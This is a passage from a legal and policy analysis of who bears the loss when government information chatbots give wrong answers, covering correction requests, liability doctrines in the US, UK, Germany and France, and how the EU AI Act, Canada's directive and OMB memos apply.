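This is wrong. The eight months run from the end of his job, or of the coverage that came with it, so they end on 30 November 2026. If he followed the answer, he would let COBRA run out in September 2027 and could then have no cover for doctors' visits until February 2028. He would also pay a higher premium for as long as he had Part B.

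He happens to mention the answer to a friend who knows the rule, and he enrols in time. He doesn't want anyone else to be misled, so on 5 October he sends GSA a correction request with a screenshot and a link to the official page that gives the correct rule. Before sending it, he asks the chatbot twice more and gets the right answer both times.

GSA could first argue that the Act doesn't apply. OMB defines dissemination as distribution to the public that an agency initiates or sponsors, and excludes "correspondence with individuals". A chat resembles correspondence because one person asks a question and gets a reply addressed to them. But unlike a letter to one person, an America.gov answer can be stored and given to other users for up to two hours. GSA also built the site to inform the public at large. The argument that the Act applies therefore seems stronger, although no court appears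 to have considered it.

If a case ever reached the issue, a court might now look harder at OMB's exclusion for correspondence. Federal appeals courts have upheld OMB's exclusions for adjudications, in *Prime Time International v. Department of Agriculture* (2010), and for press releases, in *Harkonen v. Department of Justice* (2015), largely by deferring to OMB's reading of the Act. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024.

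GSA's second defence would be that there is nothing left to correct, because the wrong answer is gone and the chatbot now gets the rule right. Two correct answers aren't enough to show that the chatbot now gets the rule right reliably. If it still gave the wrong answer one time in 20, it would get two in a row right about 90% of the time. GSA could run a stronger test by asking the question 100 times with the cache turned off, since a chatbot with that error rate would have less than a 1% chance of getting every answer right.

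He would therefore do better to ask GSA to fix the cause of the wrong answer than to correct that one answer. He could ask it to test the question repeatedly, check which pages the chatbot retrieves, and write a fixed reply about COBRA and Medicare. He could also ask for a notice on the site, so that others who saw the wrong answer might learn of the error.

Under OMB's guidelines, an agency has to make only the degree of correction that it considers appropriate for the nature and timeliness of the information, so GSA has wide discretion to do less. A 2019 OMB memo gives agencies 120 days to respond. That period would end on 2 February 2027, two months after the enrolment deadline for anyone in the bus driver's position. If he disagrees with the response, he can ask GSA to reconsider.

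The bus driver could complain only because he had found out that the answer was wrong, and by then he no longer needed the correction.

### Can he go to court?

The Information Quality Act probably doesn't let people sue over what a government chatbot says. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a salt industry group and the US Chamber of Commerce challenged statements by a federal health institute that eating less salt lowers blood pressure. They wanted the underlying data from a trial the institute had funded. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, Maryland and three other states, ruled that they had no standing to sue. The court reasoned that the Act tells the Office of Management and Budget to write guidelines but gives outsiders no legal right to information or to its correctness.

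The practical argument for this ruling is that if anyone could sue over the quality of official information, every industry with an unwelcome health warning could keep it in court for years. The salt producers were trying something close to that. But the ruling also lets an agency reject a justified complaint about a false page without court review. Courts elsewhere aren't bound by *Salt Institute*, but people who have sued under the Act have had little success.

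The bus driver can still complain to GSA, to his member of Congress or to a reporter. The reporter might well be the quickest.

### Notice of changes

The Paperwork Reduction Act, better known for limiting how many forms agencies can impose on people, also governs how agencies give information out. Under 44 U.S.C. 3506(d), each agency must ensure "timely and equitable access" to its public information, regularly seek public input on how it distributes that information, and encourage a diversity of public and private sources for it. The agency must also give adequate notice when it starts, substantially modifies or ends a "significant" information product.

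On Wednesday morning, a person in Arkansas could learn from the chatbot who won in 2020 and a person in New Jersey couldn't. That was hardly equitable, but both could still open the National Archives' website, so a court would probably find that they still had access to the information. The argument that the government had breached the access duty would be much stronger if agencies closed their own pages and left the chatbot as the only source. The duty to encourage a diversity of sources also weighs against closing those pages.

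The notice duty fits America.gov better. The site is surely a significant information product, since the government wants everyone to start there. Correcting one sentence in the chatbot's system prompt wouldn't be a substantial modification, but telling it to stop answering questions about elections or prices arguably would be, because every user would lose a whole subject at once. GSA could comply by keeping a public log of when the chatbot stopped answering each kind of question and why.

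GSA might object that it has to be able to block a dangerous answer within minutes, and that describing its filters helps people get around them. The first point is a good reason to allow notice on the same day instead of in advance. The second doesn't apply to most changes of subject, because a user who gets a refusal already knows that the filter exists. (Federal rules on agencies' own use of AI may add further duties to test and monitor the chatbot.)

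The Paperwork Reduction Act also does not expressly let people sue over this section. They have to use the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows courts to review final agency decisions. This has worked for web pages. In *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management* (2025), doctors sued after health agencies took down pages under the same January 2025 order that led to the redacted survey questions. They argued, among other things, that the agencies had not given proper notice. Within a week of the lawsuit, a federal judge ordered the agencies to restore the pages, and the judge ruled for the doctors that July.

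The doctors could name the missing pages and explain how they had used them to treat patients. A user of America.gov would have a harder time, because she would need to show that GSA had decided to change the answers, and GSA holds the evidence of that. She would also need to show how the change had harmed her. The known refusals of 29 and 30 September ended within hours, so a court might well consider the dispute over before it could hold a hearing.

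## Who bears the loss from a wrong official answer

People who act on a wrong answer from a government usually bear most of the loss themselves, because courts are reluctant to let an official's mistake override the law. How much they bear depends on the country, what they asked and whether they can prove what answer the chatbot gave. By contrast, an airline had to compensate a passenger in 2024 for a false answer from its chatbot.

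### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for travel due to a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid full price for flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied within a week.

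Air Canada refused to refund the difference because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule. After Moffatt sent a screenshot, an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated it as a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

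1. The company owed the customer a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. The customer reasonably relied on the statement.
5. That reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers considered the chatbot part of the website, and thought customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another.

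Moffatt won on all five elements and received $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (The tribunal seems to have made two addition slips of $10, both against Moffatt. On its own figures, the damages should have been $670.88.)

The ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is famous but carries little legal weight. In an email to a law discussion list titled "Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149", Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. That seems fair, partly because Air Canada gave the tribunal little to analyse. The airline provided no information about how the chatbot worked and relied on contract terms it did not produce. Another list member asked in the same thread (continued in Daly, 2024) whether such terms would be enforceable against a consumer.

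Still, Sookman (2024), in *moffatt v air canada a misrepresentation by an ai chatbot*, describes the result as an incremental step from earlier cases, which held people liable for their pre-programmed tools. By July 2026, courts, regulators and insurers were making businesses pay for answers their chatbots had made up, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

### The same claim against a British authority

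Suppose the pensioner with a £33,000 pension and £4,000 in rental income asks an official chatbot whether she must repay her £200 winter fuel payment. It tells her she doesn't need to, the same answer GOV.UK Chat gave its testers. The answer is followed by a warning that it may be wrong and a link to the correct page. She reads only the first line, buys a heater she would not otherwise have bought, and leaves the payment off her tax return. HMRC later asks for the £200 with interest and considers a penalty.

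English law has a version of Moffatt's claim, called negligent misstatement. The pensioner's first difficulty would be showing that the chatbot's operator owed her a duty of care. Under *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), someone who gives information can owe such a duty if they take on responsibility for its accuracy. Public bodies sometimes do, as in *Welton v North Cornwall District Council*, where the Court of Appeal held a council liable after its inspector told guest house owners to carry out expensive building work that the law did not require. But that inspector dealt with the owners in person and knew they would obey, whereas the chatbot's operator doesn't know that the pensioner exists, and its terms make her responsible for checking.

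She would also have to show negligence, and one wrong answer doesn't prove it. Rivers inferred carelessness with almost no discussion of how Air Canada had built or tested its chatbot. A government with good test results could argue that it took reasonable care and that a few errors were unavoidable, so better testing would make it harder for people who still got wrong answers to win. An authority that left its chatbot running after newspapers had published the errors, as New York did, would have a much weaker defence.

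Proving loss may be the largest obstacle to a claim. Damages for negligent misstatement put people in the position they would have been in without the statement, and the pensioner already owed the £200 before she asked. At most she could recover the interest, any penalty and perhaps part of the cost of the heater, since she still has it.

In Moffatt v. Air Canada, tribunal member Rivers awarded Moffatt the difference between the full fare and the bereavement fare, which came close to making the airline honour its chatbot's answer. An airline can choose to charge less for a seat, but a tax office has much less freedom to collect less tax than a statute requires.

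A wrong answer about a benefit can cause a more obvious loss. If the chatbot tells someone that she can't get Pension Credit and she finds out a year later that she could, she can normally backdate her claim by only three months, so she loses nine months of payments she was eligible for.

### Wheat, overtime and the US Treasury

American federal law treats the government very differently from a company. In 1945 two Idaho farmers asked a local committee about federal crop insurance and explained that 400 of their 460 acres of spring wheat were on land already sown with winter wheat. The committee, acting for the government's insurer, told them the whole crop was insurable. Drought destroyed most of it that summer, and the insurer refused to pay because a regulation excluded reseeded wheat.

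In *Federal Crop Ins Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), Justice Frankfurter wrote for a 5–4 majority of the Supreme Court and assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay the farmers. The government did not have to pay because it had printed the relevant regulation in the Federal Register seven weeks before they applied, and the regulation bound them whether or not they had read it. Justice Jackson objected in dissent that a farmer who kept up with the Federal Register "would never get time to plant any crops".

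*Merrill* shows that a duty to publish can also work against the public. Once the government has published a rule, it can hold people to that rule even if its own agent misstated it. A link to the correct rule below a chatbot's wrong answer could similarly allow the government to hold the user to that rule.

*OPM v. Richmond* (1990) now controls most claims for money. Charles Richmond, a Navy welder with failing eyesight, retired on a disability pension and drove a school bus part time. He would lose the pension if his earnings reached 80% of the current pay for his old job. Before taking on overtime in 1986, he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist told him that the limit mattered only if he reached it two years in a row, and gave him an official form with the same rule. But Congress had cut the period to one year in 1982. Richmond earned $19,936, and the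 Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which ran the pension scheme, stopped his payments for six months, a loss of $3,993.

Richmond relied on estoppel, a rule that stops a party from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected his claim in four steps:

1. The Constitution's Appropriations Clause lets money leave the Treasury only if Congress has appropriated it by law.
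2. Congress had appropriated this fund for benefits "as provided by" the pension statute.
3. The statute denied benefits to anyone who reached the limit.
4. Congress had therefore appropriated nothing for Richmond's missing six months, and a court could not order OPM to pay.

The majority also feared that officials who disliked a restriction could defeat it by telling people it didn't apply. A chatbot increases this danger because a single change to its system prompt can alter the answer everyone gets.

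Justice Stevens agreed that Richmond should lose but called the constitutional argument "a red herring". He pointed out that Congress appropriates money for whole programmes, so a payment is still appropriated even if it results from a mistaken reading of the rules. Justice Marshall, dissenting, would have read an exception into the statute for people misled by the responsible authorities. Stevens's point is hard to answer, but six justices joined the majority opinion. *Congress’s Power Over Appropriations*, a Congressional Research Service report, states the rule that officials cannot use their powers to compel payments from the Treasury without an appropriation.

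A negligence claim like Moffatt's would fail too. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for many of its employees' wrongs, but the official text on GovInfo excludes claims arising out of "misrepresentation, deceit, or interference with contract rights". Frank (1953), writing for a federal appeals court in *Jones v. United States*, explained that this exception covers negligent statements as well as fraudulent ones, because "deceit" already means a fraudulent statement and "misrepresentation" would otherwise add nothing.

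People who want to avoid a punishment may have a better chance than people who want money. *Richmond* left open whether estoppel could ever work outside claims on the Treasury. In a concurring opinion, Justice White suggested that an earlier case, in which the government had prosecuted a company for discharging waste into a river, may have rested on estoppel. The company argued that the regulator's own reading of the law had misled it. A business that faced a federal fine for doing what an official chatbot had called legal could make the same argument. (State law, not *Richmond*, would have governed claims against New York City over MyCity.)

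### "Officer", "agent" or "official source"

Congress can protect people who rely on wrong advice, and sometimes has. In 1981 the Supreme Court rejected a claim by a woman who had missed out on Social Security benefits because an official wrongly told her she wasn't eligible. In 1989 Congress passed a law for people in that position. If misinformation stops someone from applying, the agency must treat them as having applied on the day they received the misinformation, or on the day they became eligible if that was later.

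The law covers misinformation from "any officer or employee of the Social Security Administration". A chatbot is neither, and America.gov belongs to a different agency. The retired bus driver who received a wrong answer about Medicare enrolment would have a stronger case, because the Medicare statute lets the government correct enrolment mistakes caused by an "officer, employee, or agent" of the federal government. He could at least argue that a chatbot answering questions on the government's behalf is its agent.

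The Social Security rules on overpayments are even more generous to someone who has to pay money back. They can excuse a person who accepted a payment because of wrong information from an "official source", a phrase that fits an official chatbot quite naturally. An American in the pensioner's position would still have to show that she accepted the money because of the answer, which is difficult if the money arrived automatically before she asked.

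Nobody seems to have chosen these words with chatbots in mind. Congress and the agencies could remove the differences by covering any information the government provides, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

### A clear assurance

British courts have more room to hold a tax authority to its statements, because HMRC has some discretion over how it collects tax. Taxpayers mainly rely on the doctrine of legitimate expectation, and the test comes from *MFK Underwriting* (1989). Agents in the Lloyd's insurance market had asked the tax authority how it would tax gains on certain bonds, and argued that its replies promised favourable treatment. They lost because the replies weren't clear enough.

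Lord Justice Bingham said that the taxpayer must put "all his cards face upwards on the table", make it plain that he wants a considered ruling, and explain how he will use it. He said the authority's answer must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification".

"No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment" is clear, but the pensioner would probably fail almost every other part of the test. She didn't mention her rent or ask for a considered ruling, no official considered her case, and the warning below the answer qualifies it. HMRC could also argue that the assurance wasn't its own, because GDS runs the chatbot. A board that heard Richmond's appeal raised a similar objection, noting that his advice had come from the Navy and not from OPM.

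General guidance can in principle bind HMRC, the UK tax authority. In *Gaines-Cooper* (2011), taxpayers relied on an official booklet about when someone stops being resident in the UK. The Supreme Court accepted that such a booklet could create a legitimate expectation, but read it as a whole and found that it didn't promise what they claimed. A judge would presumably also read a chatbot's answer as a whole, including any warning shown with it and perhaps the page it links to.

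Even a strong case would hardly be worth bringing. The pensioner would need judicial review, a court procedure for challenging official decisions, and would normally have at most three months to start it. The costs could easily be many times £200.

EU law has its own version of legitimate expectation, which binds EU institutions and national authorities when they apply EU law. It requires precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from authorised and reliable sources. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that nobody can rely on an assurance that contradicts a clear provision of EU law. The consistency requirement could disadvantage chatbot users who check their answers. A farmer who asks twice about an EU subsidy and gets a "yes" and then a "no" would have a weaker claim than if he had stopped after the first answer.

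A complaint is the pensioner's most realistic option in Britain. She can complain to HMRC, then to the Adjudicator, who reviews HMRC's handling of complaints, and finally, through her MP, to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman. She doesn't have to prove a duty of care, and under the Ombudsman's principles, answers should be complete as well as accurate. Any payment would probably cover her costs and inconvenience, but not the £200.

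The government doesn't have to follow the Ombudsman's recommendations. In March 2024 the Ombudsman recommended payments of £1,000 to £2,950 for women the benefits department had been too slow to notify of a rise in their state pension age. The government rejected the payments that December.

A taxpayer who follows wrong advice from HMRC may at least escape a penalty. Under HMRC's penalty guidance, they are treated as having taken reasonable care, provided they gave all the details when they asked.

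### Germany and France

A German pensioner would start with a rule much more favourable to her. The German state is liable when an official negligently breaches a duty owed to the person harmed, and the courts have long held that official information must be correct, clear and complete, even if the official had no obligation to answer. She would not have to show that the authority had taken on responsibility for its answer, and an answer that left out the rule on rent would breach the duty even if everything it said was true.

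She would still need to show fault, presumably in how staff had chosen, set up or supervised the chatbot. In 1986 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed compensation without fault for an accident at a junction where faulty traffic lights had shown green in conflicting directions. It relied on a state law on unlawful official measures. The same reasoning may not apply to a chatbot, because people don't have to obey it as drivers have to obey a traffic light.

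Damages put a person who relied on a wrong official answer in the position she would have been in if the answer had been correct. If she was wrongly told she did not have to repay money, she could recover interest or wasted spending, but she would still have to repay the money, as she would have after a correct answer.

She would need a binding assurance to keep the money. Under Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, a promise to make or not make a particular decision is valid only if the competent authority gives it in writing. Social security law has the same rule. Electronic substitutes for writing generally require something like a qualified electronic signature, which an ordinary chat message lacks.

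People who lose a benefit through bad advice have a further remedy in German social security law. The courts can require the authority to treat them as if it had advised them correctly, for example by accepting a late application, as long as the law allows the authority to do so. Claimants don't have to prove fault. The remedy resembles the American law of 1989, except that German judges developed it themselves.

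Since 2018, French law has let people rely on the interpretation of a rule, "even if erroneous", in an official circular or similar document published on a designated government website. They can rely on it until the authority changes it, provided their situation doesn't affect third parties. The right can't override rules that directly protect health, safety or the environment. Tax law has had a similar guarantee for much longer.

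How much this helps depends on where the chatbot's error came from. The pensioner could rely on the published interpretation if it were wrong and the chatbot had repeated it. In her case, the document was right and the model dropped a condition, so the guarantee doesn't protect her, because an answer written for one person isn't a published interpretation. She could still claim damages, since French courts can treat wrong official information as a fault, but they reduce the award if the person was careless. French law would also generally spare her a penalty for a first mistake made in good faith.

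A French user should save the source page as well as the chatbot's answer. If the chatbot links to the exact passage it used, she may be able to enforce that passage.

### Does the warning protect the authority?

The tribunal's decision in *Moffatt* mentions no warning, so it doesn't show how far one would protect the body that gave the wrong answer. *Hedley Byrne* suggests that a warning could protect it substantially. In that case, a bank gave a careless reference for a customer, but the claim against it failed because the bank had marked the reference "without responsibility".

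Parliament later required British businesses that disclaim liability for negligence to show that the disclaimer is reasonable or, with consumers, fair. The legislation counts public authorities as businesses. In *Harris v Wyre Forest District Council* (1989), the House of Lords refused to enforce a council's disclaimer of responsibility for its careless valuation of a modest house. The court considered how difficult the valuation was and whether buyers could realistically pay for their own survey.

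The disclaimer is harder to defend because whether someone must repay a winter fuel payment is a simple and common question, and most pensioners won't hire an accountant over £200. The authority's best reply is that following a link is free, whereas a survey costs money. But the link might not have helped her, because the page seems to confirm the answer unless she knows that her rent counts as income.

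A general warning also appears under every answer, right or wrong, so it doesn't help her judge this one. A specific warning such as "Count all your taxable income, including rent" would be far more useful to her and would protect the authority better. MyCity's warnings were general.

German authorities have less room to exclude liability for a wrong answer, because they generally need a statute to do so and a website notice isn't enough. A court could still reduce the damages awarded to someone who ignored an obvious warning.

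### What she typed, and whether she kept it

The wording of the pensioner's question could matter as much as the warning. Suppose the chatbot answers "no" to each of these:

| Her question | Her position |
|---|---|
| "Do I have to repay my winter fuel payment?" | Weak, because she gave no facts about herself |
| "My pension is £33,000. Do I have to repay my winter fuel payment?" | Better, though the authority can say that she left out her rent |
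| "My pension is £33,000 and I get £4,000 in rent. Do I have to repay my winter fuel payment?" | Strongest, because the answer is wrong on the facts she gave |

Bingham's rule that people must put their cards on the table worked well enough for Lloyd's agents with tax advisers. It is harder on someone who doesn't know which facts matter. A pensioner may not mention her rental income unless she already suspects that it counts. A chatbot that asked about other income would move her from the second row to the third. If it never asks, the authority is partly responsible for the omission it later complains about.

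A person who relied on a chatbot's wrong answer has to prove what it told her. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, Moffatt had a screenshot, and an Air Canada employee had accepted that the chatbot's words were misleading. Without the screenshot, the tribunal would have had to weigh Moffatt's memory against a web page that stated the correct rule.

The operator's records could supply the missing evidence if they still exist and the operator can find the right conversation. On a different point, Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure for what the bereavement fare would have been because Air Canada was best placed to prove it and produced no evidence. A court might likewise accept a claimant's account if an authority has the logs and won't produce them, but probably not if the authority deleted them on a normal schedule.

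Screenshots are also easy to fake. And because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, someone could ask it ten times, get nine correct answers, and keep only the wrong one. Authorities could deal with much of this by giving each chatbot conversation a reference number that the user keeps and the authority can match to its log, which wouldn't require the user's name.

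### Inland Fireworks

The authorities seized A$80,000 worth of imported fireworks from Inland Fireworks, a company in Parkes, New South Wales. The company wanted the state's Industrial Relations Commission to review the decision and asked ChatGPT how to apply. ChatGPT gave it an email address that didn't exist, according to Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* (2026), an AI incident register entry based on an ABC news report. The company emailed its application there on 3 December, one day before the deadline, and received no notice that the message had failed.

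In a ruling reported in early December 2026, Commissioner Julian Arndt refused to treat the application as valid or to allow more time. Arndt said the case demonstrated the risk of relying on an AI chatbot "without sufficient verification". The fireworks face destruction, at an estimated cost to the company of more than $100,000.

This is nearly the opposite of Rivers's view that customers needn't double-check a chatbot, but the two rulings are easy to reconcile. Moffatt asked Air Canada about its own policy, whereas Inland Fireworks asked an outside company's product for the Commission's address, which it could have checked with the Commission. Neither the Commission nor the agency that seized the fireworks had misled anyone.

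If the Commission's own chatbot had supplied the address, refusing the company more time would have been much harder to defend, because the Commission's own mistake would have caused the company to miss the deadline. Extending the deadline is probably the cheapest remedy for a wrong official answer, since it costs the treasury almost nothing and gives the company only the hearing it would have had anyway. A tribunal can't extend a deadline, however, if a statute fixes it absolutely.

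### Should the state pay?

The argument from fairness is that the government should bear the loss. The pensioner asked a sensible question through the channel the government told her to use. The government chose the model, wrote the system prompt and could have tested the answer, while she could do none of this. It can also spread the cost over all taxpayers. Jackson also appealed to fairness in the case of the Idaho farmers, writing that there was "no reason why the square corners should constitute a one-way street".

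Letting the pensioner keep the £200 is harder to justify. Her neighbour has the same income, asked nobody and repaid the money. If she keeps hers, the two pay different amounts under the same law because one received a bad answer. If the chatbot told 50,000 people the same thing, letting them all keep the money would cancel £10 million of repayments that Parliament had decided to collect.

Protecting people who rely on wrong official advice can shift the loss to someone else. An American law of 1947, which *Richmond* lists among such protections, shields employers who underpaid their staff while following certain written official interpretations, so their workers lose the wages. If a similar rule had covered MyCity's answers, an employer could have kept the tips that the chatbot said it could take. The French exception for third parties avoids this, and any protection for chatbot users should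 include one like it.

The Supreme Court's practical worry in *Richmond* was that liability would lead agencies to give "not more reliable advice, but less advice", and that people who can't afford private advice would suffer most. Marshall replied that courts had left open the possibility of estoppel claims for almost 30 years with no noticeable drain on public money. His reply addresses the worry about ruinous cost better than the worry that agencies would give less advice. A cautious agency could easily set its chatbot to refuse any question about money, and nobody would count the people who gave up looking for an answer.

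But governments now have their own reason to keep chatbots answering, because they hope to reduce calls to expensive phone lines. They could also limit redress to cancelling penalties and interest, reopening missed deadlines and refunding wasted costs, while still collecting the tax that everyone else owes. The pensioner would repay her £200 and might get something towards the heater.

A rough calculation suggests that compensating people for inaccurate answers is affordable. At its pilot's error rate, GOV.UK Chat would give about 4,400 inaccurate answers a day if it handled 50,000 questions. If one in a hundred of those answers led to a successful claim averaging £100, compensation would come to £4,400 a day, or about nine pence per question, before the cost of handling the claims.

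## Rules written for AI, applied to an information chatbot

Several governments have written rules for their own use of AI, but the strictest apply to systems that help decide people's cases, which usually excludes information chatbots. The rules that do cover these chatbots require the operator to disclose that the chatbot is an AI or to publish a description of it. These requirements do little for someone who has already acted on a wrong answer.

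Suppose a national benefits agency runs a chatbot on a language model that answers from the agency's own web pages. A woman who looks after her disabled father asks whether she can claim a carer's benefit. She gives her wages, which are slightly above the earnings limit, and the chatbot replies that she earns too much. But the rules let her subtract what she pays someone to sit with her father while she works, which would bring her under the limit. She doesn't apply, and loses a year of payments before a friend corrects her. She would fare roughly like this under each set of rules:

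| Rules | Do they cover this chatbot? | What the carer gains |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes | A notice that she is dealing with an AI |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Probably not | Nothing |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Probably not | Nothing |
| US memorandum M-25-21, "high-impact" rules | Probably not | Nothing |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Yes | A public description of the chatbot and an address to write to |

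### Telling people that it is an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a system that interacts directly with people to make sure they know it is an AI. The European Commission (2026) lists public service chatbots as an example in its guidelines on the article. An authority counts as the provider if it develops a chatbot, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A benefits agency that does this can't leave it to the company that made the model to inform users.

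The provider can skip the notice if it is obvious that the user is talking to an AI, but the Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". It also excludes systems open to a general public that includes elderly people or others who may find it less obvious. A notice buried in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". One prominent notice at the start will usually do, although the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings such as financial advice and legal assistance. A benefits chatbot seems close enough to those settings that a cautious agency would repeat the notice.

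Article 50 doesn't require a notice for some answers that can be just as wrong as those it covers. The Commission doesn't count simple rule-based replies as AI, so a scripted chatbot like Canada's Charlie would probably fall outside the article. Officials also don't have to disclose that AI drafted a reply if they properly review it before sending it. The Bellingham resident who complained about snow and got a reply written by ChatGPT might therefore not have been entitled to a notice in Europe.

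Article 50(4) separately requires a label on AI-generated text that an organisation publishes to inform people about matters of public interest, which include public services. The Commission's test for publication is whether a fairly large number of unrelated people can read the text, "simultaneously and/or successively". A reply to one person probably doesn't meet that test, but an answer that a European chatbot stored and gave to later users, as America.gov may do, could.

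The notice is meant to stop people from relying too heavily on the system. interface's *Position Statement* objects that telling people that content is AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. The research it describes is about false images, so the finding may not apply to a sentence about earnings limits. For the carer, the notice has the same weakness as a general warning, because it appears above both right and wrong answers.

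National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these duties, according to the European Commission, and the EU's AI Office enforces them for the systems it supervises. DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* adds that the AI Office has set up tools for individuals to report suspected breaches. The carer could use these tools if the notice was missing, but if the agency did show it, the agency has complied with Article 50 even if the chatbot's answer was bad.

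### The same question from the other side of the desk

The AI Act's demanding rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Such systems must be accurate enough for their purpose, come with instructions that include accuracy figures, keep logs, and allow human oversight. The carer would benefit from all of this, especially a log of what the chatbot told her.

The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether someone is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. One example in the European Commission's *Essential Services* is a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular person's application for care benefits. It is high-risk because its answers influence the decision. The page has no example of a chatbot that answers the same questions for the applicant.

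If the carer had submitted an application and a case handler had asked the chatbot whether her care costs counted, the strict rules would apply. They probably don't, because she asked it herself. Yet a case handler would be much better placed than she was to notice the mistake, and she could have appealed against the handler's decision.

Her chatbot could arguably be treated as high-risk anyway. Under the Act, a system's classification depends partly on how its provider promotes it, and an agency that advertised its chatbot with "would I get it?", as DSIT did for Pension Credit, would struggle to deny that the chatbot was meant to assess eligibility. The Commission also treats a system that invites people to health screenings as high-risk if it checks their eligibility, even though those people haven't applied for anything.

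Other examples point the opposite way. A system that matches people with suitable support services is outside the list. A tool that shows applicants how their answers might affect their chance of approval is also outside it, under the separate entry for private loans. The carer's chatbot did something very close to this.

A chatbot that explains general rules is probably outside the high-risk list, but this becomes less clear the more it asks about a person's circumstances. Those questions are how it avoids leaving out the condition that matters, so an agency worried about the high-risk rules would have a reason to keep its chatbot vague.

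Official guidance is unlikely to settle the point soon. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026 with no timetable for adopting them. Even the final version won't bind anyone, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

### The rights assessment and the new dates

Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most systems on the high-risk list. The assessment covers who the system may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what the body will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The body then reports the results to the market surveillance authority. The complaints arrangement would be the useful part for the carer, but the agency has to do the assessment only if its chatbot is high-risk.

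The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made it law the following July. These are the dates that now matter for a chatbot:

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated text so that software can detect it, for systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 |
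| High-risk rules for listed uses, including Article 27 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for public authorities' older systems | 2 August 2030 |

The last date applies to systems that are in service before December 2027 and whose design doesn't change significantly after that. So even if a court ruled that the carer's chatbot was high-risk, an agency that launched it in 2026 might not have to comply until the summer of 2030.

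The European Commission's Article 50 guidelines were also delayed, because under its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) they would apply only after formal adoption in every official language. By November, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered the translations.

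### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019 and has since amended, has some of the protections the carer needs. Before launch, a federal department must score its system's likely impact, publish the result and test for errors. It must also notify the people affected, explain decisions to them and tell them how to challenge the outcome.

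But the directive applies to systems that make or support an administrative decision, which is a decision an official makes under legal powers that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests. An explanation of the earnings limit is not such a decision. The Treasury Board's separate guide to generative AI advises institutions to tell people when they are dealing with an AI tool, but the carer would again get only a notice.

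In the United States, OMB's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. Under the memo's test, quoted in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

That wording doesn't specify whose decisions count. The carer decided not to apply solely because of the chatbot's answer, and she lost a year of benefit. If decisions like hers count, that answer would be high-impact, and so would America.gov's wrong answer to the bus driver about Medicare. OMB probably had agencies' own decisions in mind, but the broader reading fits the quoted words, and an agency could adopt it without a change to the memorandum.

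If a federal agency's chatbot counted as high-impact AI, OMB's memorandum M-25-21 would require the agency to have a plan for taking it out of use when it performs badly, and to stop using it if the agency can't properly reduce the risks. New York's auditors had no such rule to invoke against MyCity, and M-25-21 wouldn't have helped them because it covers only federal agencies. M-25-21 remains in force alongside a later OMB memorandum about buying language models, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

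### Why decisions get the stricter rules

There are decent reasons to apply stricter rules to decisions than to information. A refusal changes the carer's legal position, while a wrong answer leaves her free to apply. Complying with the full high-risk rules would also be a lot of work for a small authority, which might switch off its chatbot or go back to a scripted one that answers fewer questions.

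But a wrong refusal would have come with a letter, reasons and a right of appeal. The carer lost the same money and got none of these. The agency is also less likely to discover the mistake, because it can count decisions overturned on appeal but has no record of people who never applied. The rules do leave a gap here, and it most affects people who believe the chatbot.

Closing this gap wouldn't require the whole high-risk regime. An agency could solve most of the carer's problem by keeping logs for a year, publishing accuracy figures for each benefit, and putting a "check this with a person" button under every answer about eligibility.

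### GOV.UK Chat's public record

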